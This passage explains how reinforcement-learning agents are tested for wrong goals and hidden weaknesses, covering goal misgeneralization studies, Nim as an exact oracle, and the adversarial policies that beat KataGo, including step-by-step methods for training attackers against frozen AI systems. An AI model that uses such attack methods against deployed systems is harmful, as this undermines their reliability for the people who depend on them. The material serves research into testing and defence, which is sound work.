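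*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about step 3. It introduces more than 224 variations of Atari games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory. Most of them make the game easier or leave it about as hard. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Agents did worse when the opponent's paddle stayed still while the ball moved towards the agent, although this doesn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent had looked reasonable, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

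A lower score still doesn't show whether the agent has lost its skill or has the wrong goal. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a clearer measure for robots that follow instructions. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test then pairs each instruction with the cue from another task, and the robot can do what the instruction asks, attempt the cue's task, or do neither. Counting the second outcome separately lets a tester distinguish a robot that follows the wrong cue from one that simply fails.

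Some misplaced habits hardly affect the score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and mathematics problems, which don't. They attached a meaningless tag to every factual question. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the unnecessary searches.

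### How many exceptions training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues got the same benefit by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of every level.

Some other tasks needed a higher percentage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. Their version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%, while a task in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed only 1%.

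They also proved that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when the two goals differ on a small share of the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and this share is α. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.001 and training stops within 0.001 of the best average, it may stop at this policy, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

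In one of the language model experiments, the unnecessary searches persisted when 20% of the tagged questions were exceptions and disappeared at 30%. An unnecessary search usually didn't lower the model's reward, which may be why so many exceptions were needed. When the researchers subtracted half a point for every search that a second language model judged unnecessary, the unnecessary searches disappeared even without exceptions. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact threshold could be partly due to chance.

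### The same training with a different random seed

The second maze experiment seems to show that agents respond more to colour than to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They first found a flaw in the original set-up. Shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and used smaller mazes, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

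They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and one moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

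Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. Given the gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the way screens encode yellow, as a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. They think the agents that relied on green chose the green line, and those that relied on red chose the gem. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so what looked like a preference for shape was largely a preference for a colour channel.

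Test results for one policy may not hold for another produced by the same training procedure. If a developer finds that a policy pursues the right object and then retrains it with a new seed, the new policy may pursue a different object while scoring just as well in ordinary tests. The developer therefore has to repeat the test on the new policy, even if the first test ran for a million episodes.

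Rare outcomes make this harder. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them was highly skilled yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a developer who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of seeing none.

The CoinRun failure appeared in several training runs, so not everything depends on the seed. Brown and Young (2026) also found regularities in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 maze agents on one or two goals in turn, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. A model based on training history predicted the choices fairly well, even for agents trained in two stages when it had been fitted only to agents trained in one. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so a tester's list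 should include coincidences from earlier training. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so they couldn't measure how much retraining would change an agent's preferences.

### Coincidences that nobody has listed

The procedure can only test features that someone thought to list. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many fixed features, and give the example of an assistant trained before a pandemic to book restaurant tables. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a policy that responds to either of two cues, because the other cue is still present. Testing all combinations solves that problem, but ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations.

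Language models can help extend the list. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes AutoElicit, a system for testing agents that operate computers. Language models suggest unwanted behaviours that might occur in a task, make small changes to harmless instructions, run the agent and revise the changes based on what it did. Another option is to use a policy that people can read, such as the decision trees in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which choose actions through a series of simple questions. In one case study, the goal was always in the top right corner, and the tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the general task. An automated search for bad layouts, like the one for mazes, could also expose the CoinRun failure, but only if it could move the coin.

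Minimax-regret training runs such a search while the agent learns. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. If the mouse ignores cheese worth 1 point and goes to an empty corner, its regret is 1, but if the cheese is in that corner, its regret is 0. An adversary looks for levels with high regret and the agent trains on them, so levels that expose a wrong goal become common. Impossible levels have no regret because even the best policy earns nothing there, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

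Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works in the ideal case. If a policy that can see the whole level has a regret of at most ε on every possible level, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it encounters in deployment.

In practice, the result depends on how well the adversary can estimate regret. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, which was too few for ordinary training to succeed. The best method succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. A more realistic method uses the highest return seen on each level instead. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on the levels that mattered, so this method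 underestimated regret on those levels, and its most flexible version did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this weakness.

The adversary could prevent the failure even when none of the original levels separated the goals, as long as it could edit levels to separate them. Developers don't have to identify the coincidence in advance, but they do have to build an editor that can break it and a reward that is still correct after the edit. For example, an editor that can move the cheese but not change its colour will never reveal that the mouse is looking for any yellow object.

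## Nim, where every error can be counted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' best method relied on a program that calculated the best possible return on each level. Few tasks have such a program, but for Nim a person can do the calculation on paper. Researchers can therefore check an agent's move in any position without waiting to see whether it loses the game.

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several piles. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

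To find the right move, write the piles in binary and take their exclusive-or: each column of the result is 1 if that column contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This result is called the nim-sum. A player wins by leaving the opponent a nim-sum of zero every time. Here is a position with piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First pile | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
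| Second pile | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third pile | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| Nim-sum | 2 = 010 | 0 = 000 |

To make the nim-sum zero, a player must change one pile to the exclusive-or of its size and the current nim-sum. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 2, so the 3 would have to become 1, the 4 become 6, or the 5 become 7. Piles can only shrink, so the only winning move is to cut the 3 to 1.

If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes at least one binary digit of one pile, which makes the nim-sum nonzero. If it is nonzero, at least one move makes it zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who makes the nim-sum zero on every turn takes the last counter.

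### Agents trained by self-play

In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in March 2026), Zhou and Riis trained Nim agents in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. The policy output of each agent's neural network gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore.

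The agent plays against itself, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. As the network improves, it should guide the search better, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

| | Five piles | Six piles | Seven piles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting piles | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | The same and 11 | The same and 11, 13 |
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
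| Simulations per move in training | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Policy output's favourite move | Much better than random | Less far above random | About as good as random |
| Value output's accuracy | 90% | Just over 60% | About 50% |
| Positions that the player to move can win | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The last row follows from the solution. With five piles, the nim-sum is zero in 384 of the 3,840 positions, so a network that classified every position as a win would also score 90%. The value output correctly classified at least one losing position, the one the opponent faces after the correct opening move. But its 90% accuracy is weak evidence that it could distinguish winning positions from losing ones in general.

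More search did not reliably make up for a poor network. This table shows how much of its effort the search spent on a winning move:

| Position | Winning move | 64 simulations | 1,024 | 65,536 | 4,194,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Take 7 from the 9 | 1.56% | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.00021% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | Take all 10 | 4.68% | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | Take 7 from the 11 | 1.56% | 1.66% | 0.89% | 1.15% |

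In the five-pile position, the policy output assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which loses. The search tried the winning move only about nine times in 4.2 million simulations, more than a thousand for every position in the game. In the six-pile position, the search found the winning move, but only after far more than the 60 simulations per move used in training.

### Champions and experts

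The five-pile agent gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9%, but it made a serious error in a position that could arise later. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, while an expert finds the right move in every position that legal play can reach.

Suppose a game starts with one pile of 2 and a hundred piles of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of 2, because the players then take the other hundred piles one at a time, starting with the second player, and the first player takes the last one. A champion needs to know only that opening move, but an expert must also know what to do if the pile of 2 is still there after some of the others have gone. The right move is to take both counters if the number of piles of 1 left is even, and one counter if it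 is odd.

Zhou and Riis measured competitive strength with Elo ratings calculated from games against earlier versions of the same agent. The rating rose quickly with five piles and more slowly with six, and with seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. A rising rating shows that an agent beats its predecessors, but not that it is a champion, since a perfect opponent might still beat it.

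### Why the rule is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column, meaning whether the column has an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit in a column changes the nim-sum, so a partial view of the board is almost useless. Suppose every pile can hold from 0 to 7 counters and one pile is hidden. Whatever the other piles are, exactly one of the hidden pile's eight possible sizes makes the position a loss. In Go or chess, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, and a network can gradually improve on that idea.

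Self-play also produces wrong labels. If a player in a losing position wins because the opponent blunders, the network learns to treat that position as a win. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could make a network's parity predictions no better than guessing.

One experiment replaced the network with a table that stored a separate estimate for each position, to distinguish the network's difficulties from those of self-play. With five piles, the table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. This is good evidence that the network had trouble applying what it learned in one position to others.

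They also tried a version in which each player owned certain piles, and the network learned to play it within ten rounds. They take this as further evidence that parity is the main problem. But this version is also easier in other ways, because a player's best strategy is always to take one counter from a pile they own.

Neural networks can represent the solution. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs a network's weights without training, and the network plays three-pile Nim correctly in all 512 positions.

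Networks can also learn the nim-sum from examples. In *NIM/Deep Learning*, Friedman (2017) published an exchange with the machine learning researcher John Schulman, who had trained two kinds of network to calculate it for up to ten piles. Schulman saw "no fundamental reason" why self-play should fail, though he expected it to need a huge number of games. This is the best objection to treating Zhou and Riis's results as a general limit on self-play. Schulman's networks received each pile as a binary number, while Zhou and Riis's received a row of individual counters and had to learn to count them first. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that such agents can't master Nim, and they leave other network designs and newer versions of AlphaZero to future work.

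### Seeing the previous position

Riis (2024) points out in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a player who has just left a nim-sum of zero can look at what the opponent changed and make a matching change. The player doesn't need to recalculate the nim-sum from the whole board.

Suppose the piles are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 4. The exclusive-or of 5 and 4 is 1, so the player needs to change a pile by the same amount. Cutting the 3 to 2 does this, because the exclusive-or of 3 and 2 is also 1, and it leaves piles of 2, 4 and 6, which again have a nim-sum of zero.

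Riis tested the idea on Nim with 20 piles of up to 15 counters. He trained two networks on 80% of a million examples, all labelled with correct answers. The network given only the current position found a winning move in about 8% of test positions, while the one also given the previous position did so in over 99.99%. Because the training labels were correct, label errors can't explain the first network's failure.

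The second network stayed near 54% for a while before improving. Because the right answer is known exactly, Riis could see what was still wrong. At one checkpoint it made 46,206 mistakes on 100,000 positions, and in all but two of them only the last binary digit of the change was wrong. A count of wins and losses would not have revealed this pattern.

The matching rule works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so a player who starts from a winning position must find the first move some other way. Riis also trained each network only once and did not show that an agent could discover the rule through self-play.

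He proves that a restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and tight limits on its weights and thresholds, can't play perfectly on boards of every size if it sees only the current position. The networks in his experiments are not of this kind, so the proof doesn't explain why they failed.

### Using the exact answer as a test oracle

The nim-sum is an ideal test oracle because it can be used to check every move without a human or a simulated game. For five piles, a tester can run the policy on all 3,840 positions and get its true error rate, without needing the rule of three. The tester should leave out the 384 positions in which every move loses, as Lin and colleagues leave out failures that no agent could avoid.

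The error rate still depends on how often each position comes up, but a tester who knows the result for every position can calculate the rate for any mixture of positions without running the agent again. For example, they could work out how much worse the agent would do if an opponent steered it towards its mistakes.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses exact solutions to measure separately how far the value estimates are from the truth, how much value each chosen move loses compared with the best move, and how often the agent gets a worse result than it could have against a perfect opponent. These errors don't always occur together. For example, if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the values are wrong but the agent still picks the best moves.

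Win rates are harder to interpret because they also depend on the opponent's mistakes. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the stronger language models won nearly every game of Nim against a tree-search program. The program could have forced a win in half of those games, so the models owed many of their victories to its errors, though they may still have played well. The study suggests that the models benefit from applying a known formula, which an agent that learns only from self-play doesn't have.

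Even an exact oracle needs checking. Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the pile of 9 as a winning opening move in the seven-pile game, but that move loses because it leaves a nim-sum of 4, and the winning move from that pile is to take three.

### Games without a formula

Nim is an impartial game: both players have the same moves available. By a classic theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim pile of some size if the game must end and the last player to move wins. Zhou and Riis conclude that the difficulties they found extend to impartial games generally. Riis is more cautious in his later paper, where he notes that finding the size of the equivalent pile can itself be very hard, and that not every impartial game involves a difficult parity problem.

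Researchers can also test agents exactly in games that have no simple formula, as long as a computer can solve them. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used solvers to check agents in Connect Four and in Chomp, an impartial game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular board and try not to take the poisoned corner. They trained some agents in the usual way and gave others extra training on the solver's moves. These are the shares of moves that were correct:

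| Game | Training | In the agent's own games | In randomly generated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Usual | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Usual | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Usual | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 82.9% |

On the larger Chomp board, the agent with extra training made no mistakes in 60 complete games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, so it would have looked perfect to someone who watched only its games. The random samples were small, and on the smaller board the difference went the other way. Showing the agents earlier positions didn't help in Chomp, where one move can remove a large part of the board and there is no simple change to match.

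These results make it less likely that the gap between strong and perfect play is specific to Nim's formula, but they don't show that parity causes the gap in other games. Kong and colleagues suggest that wrong labels from self-play contribute, but the evidence is mixed. On the smaller Chomp board, the agent with extra training played far better than the ordinary agent, even though players went on to win from 14% of the losing positions in its games, compared with 3% in the ordinary agent's.

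In chess, search often compensates for what the network misses. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a position built to resemble a small game of Nim. Its policy output preferred a losing pawn move, but the search found the right move almost immediately. In another position, even after more than a million search steps, Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves. KataGo's losses to a trained adversary are further evidence that a very strong player need not be an expert.

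Chess endgame tablebases list the correct result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to count an error whenever a move worsened the result the player could force, and found that even the world's best players make such errors at a noticeable rate.

For positions with more pieces, a tester can check a program's evaluations for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of a position and its mirror image, which should be equal. If they differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the true value, but both could still be wrong when they agree.

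## KataGo's weakness and the attempts to repair it

Go has no formula like the nim-sum, and the full board is far too large for a computer to solve, so a tester can't check a Go program move by move. But every game has a winner, so the tester can train an opponent against the program and see how often that opponent wins.

The idea comes from work on simulated robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. They froze each policy so that it could no longer learn, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversary to beat it. This works because a frozen opponent is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary got a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the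 number used to train the original policies.

In the blocking game, a humanoid runner has to reach a line behind another humanoid. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% of episodes. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in a contorted position. To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed value for the blocker's position, so that it could no longer see what the blocker was doing:

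| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but the adversary became almost harmless. The adversary had been winning because its posture changed the runner's observations and the runner's network responded with bad actions, not because it got in the way. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes.

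A player who falls over loses the wrestling game, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the same approach, two other victims trained with different random seeds lost 62% and 45% of games.

Further training against the adversary (adversarial training) protected the runner from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won, this time by physically interfering with the runner.

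These robots were not very skilful, and KataGo was a good way to test whether a much stronger policy would have a similar weakness.

### Go, KataGo and visits

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A player may pass instead, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

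A stone is "dead" if its owner can no longer save it, even if it is still on the board at the end of the game. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments remove dead stones only if they lie inside an area the opponent has made completely secure.

KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. Like the Nim agents, it learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and combines a neural network with a tree search. Its search is measured in visits, each of which adds one position to the tree. With a single visit, KataGo chooses its move from the network's output alone.

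*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and became superhuman at around 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer.

### How to train an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method for the attack:

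1. Freeze KataGo. The attacker can run its network on any position but can't read or change the weights.
2. Give the adversary a much smaller network with random weights. This encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.
3. Let the adversary play against KataGo, and train it only on the turns when it was the adversary's move. If it also trained on KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo.
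4. Change the adversary's tree search. In self-play, a program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves as itself. Here, whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search asks KataGo's network for a move.
5. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary wins more than half its games, move on to a later version, and after the latest version, increase KataGo's visits.

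The fifth step is necessary because a random network would lose almost every game against a strong opponent and have few wins to learn from.

In most experiments, Wang and colleagues used KataGo's network alone for the fourth step, even though it doesn't always choose the move that KataGo would play after searching. The adversary could instead run a complete KataGo search each time it reached this step in its own tree, but if KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary's search would need about 4,096 times as much computation. The adversary itself had 600 visits per move.

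### Passing too early

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network evaluates the position as if the scattered stones were dead and the game already won, so KataGo passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. KataGo gets no points for the area around the scattered stones because they are still on the board.

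In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of them. After its last move, its network predicted that it would win by about 134 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by 86.

These games were losses by the test oracle KataGo had trained with, though a Go player might object that KataGo had won and lost only on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, was set to use them, and had its options for human-style play switched off. But the weakness was shallow, and the adversary could not exploit KataGo once KataGo had 32 search visits.

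The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

The patch, however, created a new systematic failure. In a position called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo often had to move when it should have passed. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched version, but it lost to the original.

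### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues ran the whole attack again on the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It works in roughly this way:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in KataGo's area.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
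4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. A person could easily stop it, for example by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. In one analysed game, KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 188, more than 100 moves after the adversary began to surround it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

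The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. However, the adversary later trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps became deeper. The average gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

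Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that compute, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Amateurs, other programs and a human attacker

The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, it had the rank of a beginner. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating on a single scale can't represent this cycle, because such a rating implies that a player who beats a stronger opponent is likely to beat a weaker one.

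A very early version of KataGo resisted the adversary better than later, stronger versions. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, examined its games and suspected that it also failed to recognize the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even these win rates are surprising, because the best human players almost never beat these programs, but they are far below the 97% it achieved against KataGo. One reason is that the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves.

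Pelrine did much better. He studied the adversary's games and used the same plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

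The low transfer rates therefore reflected how well one trained network coped with unfamiliar opponents, and they greatly understated how common the weakness was. A tester who saw only the 3.5% transfer rate against ELF OpenGo might have concluded that it was nearly safe. Pelrine could adapt the plan to each opponent because he understood what the failures had in common.

Professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary games.

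### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a ring was in danger. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. As Go players discovered other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, he added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%, so part of what it had learned was specific to the improved networks.

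Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The last column below gives the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of the victim's:

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
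| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

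The first row shows 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.

The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games to a retrained one. It also had a weakness that didn't involve rings, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. This gives a dead group of the adversary's stones a chance to come back to life.

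KataGo's network receives the list of moves that the repetition rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid playing the gift. KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift even without the rule. The attack depends on KataGo searching just far enough ahead to play the gift but not far enough to reach the result, and it succeeded much less often above about 1,000 search visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and trained it for another 293 V100 days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the May network.

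The newest KataGo network in these experiments is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, so the win rates above may not hold for the versions people use today.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only add positions that somebody had found, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary, then repeated two steps nine times. First they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most of its games or used up its allotted compute.

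Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game, even though every adversary played poorly by normal standards. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of games against the final version.

After nine rounds, the final KataGo still lost 59% of its games at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained against it. Like all the earlier adversaries, it won by capturing a ring. The rings differed in size and position, and especially in the shape of the stones inside them. For example, the inner group was very large in the second round and a small diamond in the ninth.

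A person who can defend against one of these rings can defend against all of them, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. WEDGE's training on hard-to-see objects worked better on new cases of the same kind, but its test houses contained no opponent looking for the kinds that training had missed.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against known ones (5,114 V100 days compared with 282). Tseng and colleagues suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect KataGo, but that researchers would need a way to find those attacks with less compute.

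### Is the type of network to blame?

All the Go programs that had lost to rings probably used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network updates a point on the board using only nearby points, so information crosses the board in small steps. Wu suggested that the network can't detect when information travelling around a ring has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

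Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself is the problem. When they broke the ring in a position by changing one or two stones, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the winning side and the best move stayed the same. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in two or three of the 256 channels of one late layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

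To test whether convolution alone explains the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a network without convolution, by self-play in the same way as KataGo. They used a vision transformer, which lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part in a single layer. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits.

The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer. After further training, it won 78%, even with the transformer at 65,536 visits. A small convolutional network, trained in the same way for comparison, was also highly vulnerable to the retrained adversary. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger.

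Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that figure dropped to 2%. Information has little distance to travel on such a small board, so the ring's size is probably not the only cause of the error. But the transformer had only 16 layers, and they don't rule out that a deeper one would do better.

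*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that had three transformer blocks spread among seven convolutional blocks. The mixed network played better Go in general. On ring positions from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided, its average squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. What Ju and colleagues call the attack probability fell from 70% to 24%.

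The network's design therefore seems to matter, even though convolution is not the sole cause. But these positions came from an adversary trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games once the adversary had trained against it. The mixed network would have to be tested against an adversary trained against it before anyone could call it robust.

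### Too little variety in training

Since convolution is not the whole explanation, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. If both sides treat a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so neither learns from the games that it can be captured. Training against many different opponents might prevent this, but they have not tested it.

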